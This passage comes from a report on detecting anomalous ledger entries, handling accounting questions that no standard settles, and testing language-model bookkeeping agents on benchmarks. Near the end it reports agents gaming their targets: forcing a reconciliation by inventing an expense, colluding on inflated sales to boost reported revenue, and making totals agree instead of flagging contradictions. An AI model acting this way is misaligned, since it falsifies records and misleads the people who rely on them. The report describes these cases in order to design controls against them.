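| B | Nearest neighbours | 0.31–0.32 | Nearest neighbours, 0.31–0.32 |
| D | PCA and two autoencoders | 0.20–0.23 | Nearest neighbours, 0.28–0.34 |

The result for ledger D is for the average list over five runs and may not hold for a single run. For example, with a share of 20 per type, a run that finds 40 extreme amounts scores 0.2, and so does a run that finds 40 extreme payment periods. The average of these two lists has 20 of each type and scores 0.4.

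FSR also depends on how the auditor defines and weights the types. If she splits extreme amounts into high and low, they get two shares of the budget instead of one. The researchers tried 300 random sets of weights on ledger D. In 63% of these sets, nearest neighbours or another detector was certain to beat the three leaders.

### Anomalies that span several entries

In the public ledger, 20 of the marked entries are payments or other clearing entries that refer to an unrelated transaction. None of the nine detectors found more than one of these wrongly linked entries in its first 1,000 entries. Nearest neighbours found the most anomalies in its first 1,000, 215, but its first wrongly linked entry ranked 4,641st. HBOS and ECOD found only 67 and 83 anomalies in their first 1,000 entries, but they found at least one anomaly of each of the eight kinds within 1,386 and 1,103 entries, respectively.

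Even a tree ensemble trained on the true labels, which an auditor wouldn't have, failed to surface wrongly linked entries. About 67% of the 1,000 entries it ranked highest were anomalies, but none was wrongly linked. Like the other detectors, it scored each row by itself, and finding a wrong link requires comparing two entries.

A simple comparison worked much better. For each entry that settles an earlier one, the researchers counted how many of three fields (user, item description and gross amount) differed between the two. Ranking the entries by this count put all 20 wrongly linked entries and 92% of the anomalous weekend entries in the first 1,000.

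This test was added after the other results were seen, and it benefits from a quirk of the synthetic data, in which the same user normally records an invoice and its payment. Many real companies require two different people to record them as a safeguard, so a change of user would often be a good sign. A mismatch between the invoice and payment amounts is more useful, though discounts and part-payments would cause false alarms.

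### Learning from the reviewer's answers

An auditor's verdicts on the first entries could help a detector rank the rest. Gronewald and colleagues simulated this with a method called DeepSAD. A simulated auditor labels the top 25 entries as normal or anomalous, always correctly. The network then retrains to move unread entries and those labelled normal towards a central point in its internal representation, and labelled anomalies away from it. The auditor next labels the 25 unread entries farthest from the centre. After four rounds, the auditor has labelled 100 entries.

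The starting list came from the learned-code autoencoder. To separate the effect of the labels from that of retraining, the researchers also ran the same procedure without giving the network any labels. The results on the public ledger, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Anomalies in 100 entries | Kinds of anomaly, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Retraining with labels | 68.3 | 3.0 |
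| Retraining without labels | 40.3 | 3.3 |

Using the labels helped find many more anomalies, but most were of a kind already on the list. In the three runs, a single kind accounted for 60 of 71, 58 of 64 and 55 of 70 anomalies. Four of the eight kinds never appeared among the entries read.

As with selective labels in lending, the network learns only about the entries it already ranks highly. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three runs on one ledger. On the client ledgers, the procedure found 17 to 49 more anomalies than the original list, but the researchers did not record the types of anomaly.

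### The limits of planted anomalies

Researchers can count the anomalies a detector misses if they plant them, but the count depends on how they plant them. On ledger B, with 3% of postings altered, nearest neighbours found 83 anomalies in the first 100 postings when the extreme amounts and payment periods were five times the ledger's 99.9th percentile. It found 47 when they were equal to that percentile. A real fraudster would probably choose an even less conspicuous amount.

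The results also depend on how many anomalies are planted. When the altered share of ledger B fell from 3% to 0.5%, the number of altered postings in the autoencoder's first 100 fell from 43 to 7. Real misstatements are rare and almost never labelled, so nobody knows which share is closer to that of a real ledger.

The results could also understate a detector's performance, because the client ledgers may contain genuine mistakes that nobody has labelled. The study counts these as normal, so finding one doesn't improve a detector's score. The public ledger isn't an independent check, because it comes from the lead researcher's group.

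### Combining rules, detectors and a random sample

Auditors usually select entries with rules, and an anomaly detector can shorten the resulting lists. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 51,076 synthetic entries, 573 of them anomalous. Its four rules selected the 1,000 largest postings, cash payments above 1,500 euros, entries made at least ten days late, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours.

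| Method | Anomalies found | Anomalies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 573 | 0 | 10,019 |
| Isolation forest | 554 | 19 | 5,546 |
| Entries flagged by both | 554 | 19 | 1,214 |
| Isolation forest with rule results as extra fields | 573 | 0 | 1,881 |

The last method had the best results, removing 81% of the rules' false alarms without missing any anomalies, but the test favored it. The researchers planted anomalies only among entries that the rules select, so the rules couldn't miss any, and their results strongly indicated to the isolation forest which entries might be anomalies. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev left rule results out of their detectors' fields for this reason.

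The paper's own test of ranking entries within a rule's list avoids the problem, because every entry on the list has met the same rule. The rule for weekends and unusual hours selected 16,493 entries, of which 2.5% were anomalous. Of the 100 entries that the best detector ranked highest, 23% were anomalous, although an auditor wouldn't know in advance which detector was best.

A reasonable procedure based on these results is:

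1. Check that the ledger is complete by reconciling it with the trial balance (the list of every account's closing balance), as Schreyer and colleagues did.
2. List all new accounts and contra accounts, and compare each payment with the invoice it settles.
3. Apply rules for the risks identified at this company, and use a detector to rank the entries within each rule's list.
4. Run several different detectors on the whole ledger, such as nearest neighbours, PCA and ECOD, and read the top entries from each. Group legitimate rarities such as the monthly rent, so that they don't fill the list.
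5. Draw a random sample from the entries that none of these steps selected.
6. Record the type of every problem found. If the verdicts are used to retrain a detector, keep the places reserved for the other methods.

An auditor who can review 300 entries might allot 120 to steps 2 and 3, 120 to step 4 and 60 to the random sample. Neither study tested such a split or included a random sample, so these numbers are a matter of judgement.

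The random sample can reveal a common problem that the rules and detectors all miss. If all 60 entries are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unselected entries are wrong. In a ledger of 100,000 entries, that still allows for nearly 5,000 errors. The sample will almost certainly miss a very rare problem. If 20 of 102,429 entries are wrongly linked, a random sample of 60 has about a 1% chance of including any of them, so the auditor has to find them by comparing payments with invoices.

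## Recording a transaction with no settled accounting treatment

An auditor could match every payment under the manufacturer's roof contract to its paperwork and find nothing wrong. Suppose the neighbour pays 300 a month in cash for the roof and also supplies 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The software debits Cash 300 and credits Rental income 300, but doesn't record the electricity. Both accounts are used daily and the amount matches the bank statement, so nothing in the entry would trigger a detector of unusual entries.

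The entry may still be wrong, because the electricity is rent too. The manufacturer would otherwise have bought it for 250, but the neighbour could have sold it to the grid for only 100. Monthly rental income could therefore be 300, 400 or 550, with a matching electricity expense of zero, 100 or 250. Profit is 300 in each case if the manufacturer uses the electricity straight away. But the highest income figure is 83% above the lowest, which could matter to a bank whose loan requires income to stay above a set level.

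Only an accounting standard, or a policy that somebody at the company adopts, can settle which figure is right.

### New to the company, new to the standards, or newly changed

| What is new | Example | Source of the answer | Use of past entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has never had such a transaction | A manufacturer's first sale in a foreign currency | An existing standard | Other companies' entries can help |
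| No standard specifically covers it | A deposit paid to a tax authority during a dispute | Judgement, based on similar rules and general concepts | They show only what other accountants chose |
| The rule has changed | Bitcoin held by an American company after 2024 | The new rule, from its effective date | They show the old answer |

A company's own files contain no precedent for its first foreign sale or its first disputed-tax deposit, so software has to search the accounting standards to tell the two apart. For the roof contract, existing lease standards probably cover letting the roof, but valuing rent paid in electricity may take judgement.

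A change in an accounting rule is a concept shift, because the same facts now call for a different entry. Zhao and colleagues list new accounting standards among the changes that can make a previously reliable financial AI system less reliable. A company can prepare for a new accounting rule because the rule has a published date, whereas most shifts in lending come without warning.

### What accountants do when no standard applies

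Companies in many countries follow IFRS Accounting Standards, which come from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). This is a different body from the IAASB, which writes standards for auditors. IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, or IAS 8, sets the order in which management must look for an answer:

1. If a standard specifically applies to the transaction, follow it.
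2. If none does, consider the requirements in other IFRS standards for similar and related issues.
3. Next, consider the definitions of assets, liabilities, income and expenses, and the concepts for recognising and measuring them, in the Conceptual Framework, which sets out the general ideas behind the standards.
4. Management may also consider recent rules from other standard-setters with a similar framework, accounting literature and accepted industry practice, as long as they don't conflict with the sources in steps 2 and 3.

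The resulting policy has to give information that is relevant to users' decisions and reliable. To be reliable, the information must, among other things, be free from bias and reflect a transaction's economic substance, not just its legal form.

IAS 8 appears in older documents as "Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors". When the IASB issued IFRS 18, a new standard on presentation, it moved some general requirements into IAS 8 (IASB, 2024) and changed the title to match the wider content. Software that searches for a standard by its title therefore needs both names.

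An existing accounting standard may already cover an unusual transaction. In 2018, for example, the committee that answers questions about IFRS standards said that a standard's requirements apply to deals between companies under common control unless the standard specifically excludes such deals.

A disputed-tax deposit is an example of a transaction for which the search finds no settled treatment. A company disputes a tax other than income tax and thinks it will probably win, so it records no liability. To avoid possible penalties, it deposits the disputed amount, say 100, with the tax authority. A model trained on past payments to the authority would probably record the deposit as an expense.

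In January 2019, the committee found that the deposit might not fall clearly within any standard, and that no standard dealt with a similar question about whether such a right is an asset, so it applied the definition of an asset. The company gets the 100 back if it wins, and the 100 pays the tax if it loses. Either way the deposit brings a future benefit, so the company debits an asset.

The committee also considered how to measure and present the asset. It thought that standards on monetary assets might deal with similar issues, in which case management would refer to them. A single payment can therefore need step 3 for one question and step 2 for another, so a system should record the source of guidance for each question separately.

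In 2011, somebody asked the committee whether a company reasoning by analogy could borrow only certain parts of a standard. The committee replied that management has to use judgement in applying all the aspects that are relevant to the issue. For example, a company that borrows a standard's rule for recognising gains should also consider the same standard's rule for losses.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets American accounting rules. Topic 105 of its Accounting Standards Codification (ASC) covers transactions that the rules don't specifically address. A company first considers authoritative principles for similar transactions, then non-authoritative sources. It cannot borrow principles that prohibit applying the treatment to its transaction or indicate that the treatment should not be applied by analogy. A program that finds the most similar paragraph must therefore also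 check whether that paragraph's scope allows the analogy.

The non-authoritative sources include common industry practice, FASB's Concepts Statements, IFRS standards and textbooks. The weight each deserves depends on its relevance, its specificity, its author's standing and how widely companies use it. General concepts thus formally rank lower in US GAAP than under IAS 8, where management must consider them before industry practice.

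### Why competent accountants may differ

Suppose two accountants agree that the manufacturer should measure the electricity at fair value, by analogy with the IFRS rule for sellers paid in goods. One chooses 250, the price the manufacturer would otherwise have paid. The other chooses 100, the price the neighbour could get from the grid. They have the same facts but disagree about which market is relevant. A meter reading would show how much electricity was supplied, but not which price to use.

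Sometimes a standard-setter leaves the choice open on purpose. When FASB wrote its rule for crypto assets, several commenters asked whether gains and losses belong in operating income, the profit from a company's main business. They warned that without guidance, companies would reason by analogy and could end up with different practices. FASB left the answer to each company's facts and circumstances. If a company has sales of 1,000, operating costs of 900 and a crypto gain of 50, it can report operating income of 100 or 150, with the same net income either way.

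A model trained on many companies' entries may assign similar probabilities to two treatments because both are common. IAS 8 requires a company to apply its policies consistently to similar transactions, so the system should look up the company's own policy before it uses the treatment most companies use.

### Bitcoin before and after the new American rule

American accounting rules for Bitcoin have changed over time. Kahn Litwin's *FASB issues final crypto standard* explains that there was no truly authoritative guidance at first. In 2019 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, issued a non-authoritative practice aid that recommended treating crypto as an intangible asset with an indefinite life, unless special industry rules applied.

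Under that treatment, a company recorded falls in value but not rises. Suppose it bought bitcoin for 100 and the price fell to 60. It recorded an impairment loss of 40:

- Debit Impairment loss 40
- Credit Crypto assets 40

When the price rose to 150, the company recorded nothing, because the rules prohibited reversing an impairment. The bitcoin stayed on the books at 60 until the company sold it.

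FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Crypto Assets* (ASU 2023-08, issued in 2023) replaced this treatment with fair value. The company records the bitcoin at its current value at each reporting date and includes both gains and losses in net income. The rule is mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2024, though companies could adopt it earlier.

For a company that reports by calendar year and didn't adopt early, the change came on 1 January 2025. If the price was then 150, the company raised the balance from 60 to 150, before any tax effects:

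- Debit Crypto assets 90
- Credit Retained earnings 90

Retained earnings are the accumulated profits from earlier years. The 90 therefore isn't income for 2025, although the balance sheet changes in 2025.

Now suppose the company's software learned from the old entries and nobody updates it. The table shows three possible prices at the end of 2025, assuming the price moved steadily from 150:

| Price | Correct result for 2025 | Correct balance | Software's result for 2025 | Software's balance |
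|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | Gain of 20 | 170 | None | 60 |
| 130 | Loss of 20 | 130 | None | 60 |
| 50 | Loss of 100 | 50 | Loss of 10 | 50 |

The software posts nothing in the first two rows, because the old entries never recorded a rise and a price of 130 is still above 60. In the last row, its balance is correct but it reports only a tenth of the loss. If the company sells at 170, the software reports a gain of 110, when only 20 belongs in 2025.

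Anomaly detection makes this worse. A detector can score only the entries that exist, so it won't flag a missing one. And if an accountant posts the correct gain by debiting Crypto assets and crediting a gain account, the detector may flag that entry because the combination has never occurred before.

Which rule applies depends on the company as well as the transaction date. A company whose financial year began on 1 December 2024 didn't have to adopt the new rule until 1 December 2025. On 31 March 2025, it could correctly carry bitcoin at 60 while a calendar-year company carried the same amount at 150. The software therefore needs data on each company's financial year, whether it adopted the rule early and which set of standards it follows.

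It also needs to check the scope, since the rule covers only assets that meet all six of FASB's criteria:

- They are intangible assets under American rules.
- They give the holder no enforceable claim on other goods, services or assets.
- They exist on a blockchain or similar distributed ledger.
- Cryptography secures them.
- They are fungible, meaning that one unit can replace another.
- Neither the company nor a related party created or issued them.

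KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on crypto asset accounting* (2023) gives bitcoin and ether as examples of assets in scope. A unique digital artwork is out of scope because it isn't fungible. A token that gives its holder an enforceable right to receive bitcoin is also out of scope, even if its price always matches bitcoin's. More than a quarter of commenters on FASB's proposal asked it to include tokens with rights to other crypto assets. FASB declined, partly because it had not fully evaluated the consequences. It also accepted that deciding whether a right is enforceable may take judgement.

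The rule leaves other questions to existing standards, such as when a company should remove a crypto asset from its books. If the company lends out its bitcoin, software that applies only the new rule can value the bitcoin correctly but can't determine whether it should still be on the balance sheet.

### When to escalate an entry

A company can set triggers that stop the software from posting on its own and send the case to an accountant:

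| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Unseen contract terms | The manufacturer gets the solar panels for free after 20 years |
| No applicable rule found | No company policy covers rent paid in electricity |
| Conflicting treatments | Two subsidiaries record similar roof contracts differently |
| A missing fact | Nobody has recorded how much electricity the neighbour supplied |
| A new effective date | This is the first financial year to begin after 15 December 2024 |
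| Materiality | The contract is large enough to influence readers of the accounts |

The software should apply the materiality trigger to the whole contract. At 550 a month, the rent would stay under a limit of 5,000 per posting, but over 20 years it comes to 132,000. The software should also apply the trigger to the combined total of small contracts of the same type. IAS 8 lets a company disregard a policy when the effect is immaterial, but not in order to make its results look a particular way.

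Once a trigger applies, the case can go through these steps:

1. Hold the posting if no money has moved. If it has, record the payment or receipt in a marked suspense account, a temporary account for items whose proper place is unknown, so that the cash balance stays correct.
2. Write a short memo. It should give the facts and the contract clauses that matter, the possible treatments with the journal entries for each, their effect on profit and the balance sheet, and the paragraphs that support or rule out each one.
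3. Send the memo to a named person with authority over accounting policy, such as the financial controller. Her bonus shouldn't depend on the answer. The external auditor can challenge the decision but shouldn't make it, since the auditor will later have to judge it.
4. Record the decision as a precedent, together with its conditions. For example, it may apply only if the neighbour owns the panels throughout. The precedent also needs the version of the standard it relies on, so that a new rule will retire it.
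5. Search for similar past items, using contract terms as well as account names, since earlier staff may have used a different account.

How the company treats earlier years depends on what the search finds and why any old entries differ. If there were no such transactions before, or they were immaterial, adopting a policy for them doesn't count as a change under IAS 8, and earlier years can stay as they are. If accountants overlooked or misread facts that were available at the time, the old entries may contain an error that needs correcting. If the old policy was acceptable but the new one gives more relevant information, switching is a voluntary change, which the company generally has to apply to past years too.

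If a company develops its own accounting policy for a material transaction because no specific standard applies, it will probably need to disclose that policy. But under IAS 8, the company can't correct an inappropriate policy by describing it in the notes.

Escalation reduces future work by setting a precedent, which lets the software post later contracts that meet the same conditions. Until someone decides the case, escalation limits the harm but, as Zhao and colleagues observe, doesn't remove the uncertainty.

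### How suspense accounts hide errors

A suspense entry balances like any other, so the ledger looks complete even though the transaction hasn't been classified. Suppose software can't classify a payment of 40,000 as a roof repair, which is an expense, or an improvement, which adds to an asset, so it debits the payment to a suspense account. If the payment was for a repair and is still in suspense at year-end, profit is 40,000 too high.

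The account's balance can also be misleading. Payments of 80,000 and receipts of 79,500 leave a balance of only 500, even though transactions totaling 159,500 still need to be explained. A manager who checks only the balance may decide that the account isn't worth reviewing.

If a company judges its automated accounting software by the share of wrong postings, the software can score better by sending every hard item to a suspense account. Staff under pressure at year-end may then move those items into whatever account looks plausible. An anomaly detector trained on that ledger will treat both the overuse of suspense and the year-end guesses as normal.

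The company should report the number of open items, total debits and total credits separately, and the age of the oldest item. Each item needs a reason, an owner and a deadline, and the entry that clears it should refer to the decision. Before the company issues its accounts, someone has to review every open item that could be material, alone or together with others.

Held postings need the same review. Once a supplier has delivered goods, the company owes the money even if the software is holding the invoice and no one has chosen an account for it. Leaving the invoice out at year-end understates the company's liabilities.

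### A protocol for accountants who use AI

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, a preprint dated November 2026, propose a more formal way to document such decisions when a language model helps. It has four stages:

1. The accountant records her own conclusion, evidence and confidence before she sees the model's answer.
2. The model gives its conclusion, with a source for each claim and a list of missing facts and open assumptions.
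3. The accountant checks the sources and records whether she agrees, what evidence either side missed and where her reasoning differs.
4. She signs a final conclusion, which may differ from the model's.

The record includes all four stages, the accounting framework and the measurement date. It also includes either paragraph references for the relevant guidance or a reason why it is unclear whether any guidance applies. Allowing a reason instead of a reference is useful where the standards have a gap, because software might otherwise supply a plausible but irrelevant citation. For every doubtful claim, the record needs to show whether the accountant resolved it, accepted it with a reason, or withheld a decision.

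The option to withhold a decision is useful because a correct calculation doesn't settle the accounting treatment. In a hypothetical example, a loan portfolio of 1,000,000 has a 3% chance of default and would lose 40% of its value on default, so the expected loss is 12,000. The record includes that figure but leaves the proper allowance undecided, because nobody has established whether the loans are in the right risk category or whether the forecasts are adequate.

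Huang and colleagues tested whether software could enforce the order of the stages and the completeness of the records. One checker gave the intended verdict on all 26 artificial event sequences, 21 of which contained deliberate faults. Another gave the intended verdict on all 33 artificial records, 31 of which were faulty. An extended version also gave the intended verdict on 42 further records, but one of the two it accepted was a planted counterexample. The claim in that record called for one kind of credit-loss figure, while its structured fields consistently referred to another. The checker accepted the record because it couldn't compare the meaning of the claim with that of the fields.

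They also searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. The correct page ranked first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. One of the other five was a £36 million loss allowance for one category of Barclays mortgages. The top-ranked page also contained £36 million, but as the total of a different table, which gave £7 million for that category. A link to a page is therefore weak evidence unless the accountant checks the row and column.

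As Huang and colleagues state, none of these tests shows that accountants reason better with the protocol. No accountant used it to decide a case. Two people classified 20 invented task descriptions under the scheme that helps decide whether a person or the model should lead, and they agreed completely on 17. That shows some consistency in how they applied the labels, but not that the suggested division of work is good.

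The protocol could make decisions worse. An accountant who writes down a wrong answer first may become attached to it. The checks also take time, and may turn into a routine that people complete without thinking. Huang and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment with four groups: accountants working alone, with AI advice, with advice and required checks, and with advice, required checks and a chance to challenge the model.

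A company that wants evidence sooner could try the protocol on cases its policy team has already settled. It would give the same files to two groups of accountants, with only one group doing the required checks, and have experts grade the reasoning in each memo without knowing which group wrote it. For cases with several defensible answers, the experts should grade how well the memo uses facts and sources, not whether it agrees with the original decision.

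## Limiting errors by language models that keep the books

Under the protocol Huang and colleagues propose, an accountant works through every case herself. Companies also want software that prepares routine entries with little help. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that prepare journal entries, calculate accruals (costs not yet billed) and match invoices between companies in the same group. An agent here is a language model that can use other programs, such as a search tool or the accounting system, and take several steps by itself.

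### From documents to entries

Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, give the example of a manufacturer that keeps its books in dollars and buys materials for £37,480.16. Four documents matter: the invoice, a notice of the exchange rate on the invoice date (1.3234), a payment advice with a later rate (1.3720) and a bank statement. An agent could handle them as follows:

1. Ordinary software turns the documents into text.
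2. The agent receives the text, the list of accounts and its instructions. It may also search for company policies and similar past entries.
3. The model connects the four documents and proposes entries. At the invoice date the materials cost $49,601.24, so it debits Raw materials and credits Accounts payable. The payment took $51,422.78, so it debits Accounts payable 49,601.24 and Foreign exchange loss 1,821.54, and credits Cash 51,422.78.
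4. Software checks that debits equal credits and that the accounts exist.
5. A person or a preset rule approves the entries, and the accounting system posts them.

In step 3, the model writes its proposal by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. This process doesn't compare the case with the training data, so the model can produce a neat entry for the roof contract as easily as for a phone bill.

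### A training distribution that is hard to inspect

A lender can measure how much an applicant differs from its past borrowers because it has their files. A company that rents a language model usually can't make the same comparison for a transaction, because developers rarely publish the text they trained the model on. Even with that text, the company couldn't tell from a passage about leases whether the model can apply it to rent paid in electricity. The text may also contain more explanations of an old accounting rule than of its replacement.

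A company can detect a new supplier or an unseen contract clause by checking its own ledger and documents. But a case that is new to the company, such as its first sale in a foreign currency, may be common in the model's training data. Conversely, a discount scheme that the company applies every day may be missing from that data because no public text describes it.

Tumpati and colleagues note that their statistical intervals don't cover variation from unannounced model updates. A company should therefore record the model version behind each entry and rerun a fixed set of old cases when the version changes.

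### Signals that a case may be unfamiliar

The easiest error signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues warn that such estimates aren't necessarily calibrated, so entries with a stated confidence of 99% may be wrong more than 1% of the time. A company can check this against entries that its accountants have reviewed. If 40 of 1,000 entries marked "99%" are wrong, a stated confidence of 99% corresponds to about 96% accuracy for entries of that kind. This correction doesn't carry over to a new kind of contract, which has no reviewed entries.

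Some providers also report the probability of each piece of text. In free text, this partly measures wording, since "rental income" and "income from rent" split the probability between them despite meaning the same thing. It is more useful when the model has to choose one account code from a fixed list.

Another approach is to run the agent several times and compare the accounts and amounts. Suppose it processes 1,000 invoices. On 980 of them, it has a 3% chance of a random slip in each run. On the other 20, it always chooses the same wrong account. A single run would produce about 29 slips. With three runs, about 86 of the 980 invoices will have at least one slip, and the company will catch nearly all of them if it reviews every disagreement. It will catch none of the 20 consistent errors, because the three runs agree. Zhao and colleagues also point out that agreement doesn't establish that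 an answer is correct.

A failed search is a more specific warning, but many search tools always return the closest passages, even when none applies. For the roof contract, the tool would probably return the policy on ordinary rent, so the agent also has to check the policy's conditions and effective date.

Evidence checks compare the proposed entry with the documents it cites. Software can confirm that the amount, date and payee appear in the invoice, which catches invented figures. Zhao and colleagues consider these checks central to accounting and treat confidence estimates as a way to choose cases for review.

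There is little research on how well any of these signals works in bookkeeping. Zhao and colleagues found 24 studies of uncertainty in financial language models and related systems and sorted them into 26 combinations of method and task. Only two of the combinations concern accounting, compliance or financial operations. One uses evidence checks and the other uses direct estimates such as stated confidence, so neither tests repeated runs. Their search may have missed relevant work.

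### Correct entries, wrong totals

FinBalance, published in June 2026, tests the whole process of turning documents into a balance sheet. It has 710 synthetic records, each a bundle of documents for one business and one period. The documents agree in 480 records, and the other 230 each contain a deliberate contradiction, with ten records for each of 23 types. In one type, a customer pays no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate.

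For the 480 consistent records, the model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the final balance sheet. The researchers scored both the balance sheet that the model reported and one that ordinary software calculated by adding the model's entries to the opening balances.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet correct when software adds up the entries | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
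|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

Four of the models have a gap of 26 to 41 percentage points between the first two columns. To see how this can happen, suppose a company starts with 10,000 in cash, receives 4,000, and pays 2,500 and 1,200. A model may write all three entries correctly but leave the last payment out of the total and report 11,500 in cash. Software would calculate 10,300 from the same entries.

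A company can avoid this error by letting the accounting system calculate every total. Even then, the best model in the table gets 45% of the balance sheets wrong, because some of its entries are wrong or missing. Records involving foreign exchange were particularly difficult, and no model's entries for them produced the right balance sheet more than 8% of the time.

Accuracy depended more on the amount of accounting in a record than on the amount of text. Gemini's reported balance sheet was right about 90% of the time on the simplest records and at most 2% of the time on the hardest. Adding five irrelevant documents lowered the accuracy of the balance sheet calculated from the entries by 17 points, and adding thirty lowered it by 18.

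All six models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. The documents are also cleaner than real ones, with no handwriting or missing pages.

### Citations, tools and ledger feedback

Tumpati and colleagues ran further tests on a smaller set of 143 records, mostly with Gemini. Among Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. The measure is strict, since an entry that cites the foreign invoice but omits the exchange-rate notice counts as wrong. Firmer instructions about citations lowered the rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while giving the model only the relevant documents lowered it by 26, so the main difficulty was choosing the right documents.

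Access to a calculator or a search tool made little difference, partly because the models rarely used them. The researchers then required the model to respond to a check in which software calculated a balance sheet from the model's entries, compared it with the one the model had reported, and returned the difference for each section. For example, the software might show that the model reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. The model then had one chance to revise its answer, without receiving the correct figures.

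Feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested. On 45 records where Gemini's entries were right but its totals were wrong, one round of feedback fixed 84%, while picking the best of three drafts fixed 29%.

But the same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. The share of contradictory records they correctly identified fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 17 for Qwen. It also fell by 13 for Gemini, though that could be due to chance. If a model has missed an expired certificate, a message about mismatched totals encourages it to make the totals agree instead of checking the certificate again. A company could ask the model to report contradictions first and save its answer before sending feedback about totals, though the study didn't test this order.

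Without feedback, the six models noticed a contradiction in 80% of attempts and identified its type in 72%. They identified 98% of the bank statements with a wrong closing balance but only 23% of the unsupported claims to recover tax on purchases. This pattern doesn't fit the view in ICAEW's *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem* that language-model errors are essentially random. If errors cluster in particular topics, repeated runs will miss more of them than if the errors were random.

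### Errors that build up over months

Each FinBalance record covers a single period, but AccountingBench, which the AI research group Penrose published in 2025, had models close the books of a real software company using a year of its data. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but were later more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

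An error of 1% added every month would total about 12% after a year, so later months were probably worse than the first. One reason is that each month starts from the previous month's closing balances. The models also sometimes recorded transactions before fully interpreting the source data, then had trouble correcting them and stopped trying as the errors grew.

An agent that can't explain a difference may also force a reconciliation, the comparison of two records that should agree. Suppose a customer owes 4,800 and pays 2,400, but the agent records the payment twice. The ledger now shows 2,400 more cash than the bank statement. The correct repair restores the customer's debt:

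- Debit Receivables 2,400
- Credit Cash 2,400

A forced repair makes the cash balance match by inventing an expense:

- Debit Miscellaneous expenses 2,400
- Credit Cash 2,400

Both entries balance, and the bank reconciliation passes after either one. But the second entry understates profit by 2,400 and removes the record that the customer owes the company money. Next month's check won't reveal the problem, because it will start from a cash balance that agrees with the bank.

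To prevent this, the software should reject any correction that doesn't cite the original mistake. The company should also let the agent finish with an unexplained difference, because an agent judged only by whether the accounts reconcile has an incentive to force them to. Other targets can create a similar risk. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra agents with a revenue target in a simulated coffee market sold each other goods at inflated prices so that both could report more revenue.

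### Results with newer models

The more recent accounting benchmarks come mostly from companies with products to sell. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) comes from Mercor, which makes AI benchmarks, and Ramp, which sells finance software. It tested nine models in July 2026 on 160 tasks from the month-end work of ten invented companies. The tasks required an average of 7.5 files each, and a grading model checked each answer against about 14 criteria.

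Claude Fable 5 had the best score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. The researchers also ran each model eight times on every task. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight runs, or more than 21.5% fully right in at least one. A company that ran any one of these models eight times and always picked the best answer would therefore still lack a fully correct answer on at least 78.5% of the tasks.

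The study also suggests that heavy text use is an easily checked warning sign of errors. Under a fixed spending limit, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more text. A company could send unusually long runs to an accountant. It shouldn't simply cut them short, because raising the spending limit improved the scores.

*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, by the accounting software vendor DualEntry Labs, reports much higher scores for models available in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon passed 92 of 101 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 82. These tasks are short, such as choosing an account for a $450 payment to Staples, and the question often contains all the necessary facts. An answer needs only 0.8 out of 1 to pass, so a passing answer may still contain a mistake.

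DualEntry Labs ran every task three times and counted it as passed if at least two runs passed. Gemini 4 Argon passed 87 tasks in all three runs. It failed at least one run on 14 others, and at least two runs on nine of those. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the failed runs gave the same wrong answer, which a company would need to know before using disagreement between runs as a warning of errors.

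Digits, another accounting-software vendor, has tested how well language models sort transactions into accounts. Public Accountant reported in 2025 that no general-purpose model had exceeded 70% accuracy in a Digits test. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* later claimed that leading models did better than outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The two tests used different transactions, so the results don't measure progress precisely.

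Newer models are probably better at short tasks than the 2025 models were. But none of these three vendors' tests has a model keep the same company's books for many months, so they can't show whether small errors still build up as they did in AccountingBench.

### Which controls catch which errors

| Control | What it can catch or limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Double-entry arithmetic | Unequal debits and credits, wrong totals | A balanced entry to the wrong account |
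| Source links | An amount or payee that appears in no document | A misreading of a genuine contract |
| Duplicate check | A second posting after the agent retries a failed step | The same bill with a new invoice number |
| Separate preparation and approval | An entry that a careful second reader would reject | A mistake that both readers make |
| Approval bound to amount and payee | A payment that changes after approval | A wrong payment that the approver accepted |
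| Posting limits | A large error, or many small ones in a row | Errors below the limit |
| Reversals | A wrong posting, once somebody finds it | Money that has already left the bank |

Some checks have exact answers and shouldn't depend on a language model. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example that opening balances plus the period's movements must equal closing balances. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would still make 10 mistakes in 10,000 records, while ordinary software can do the sum correctly every time.

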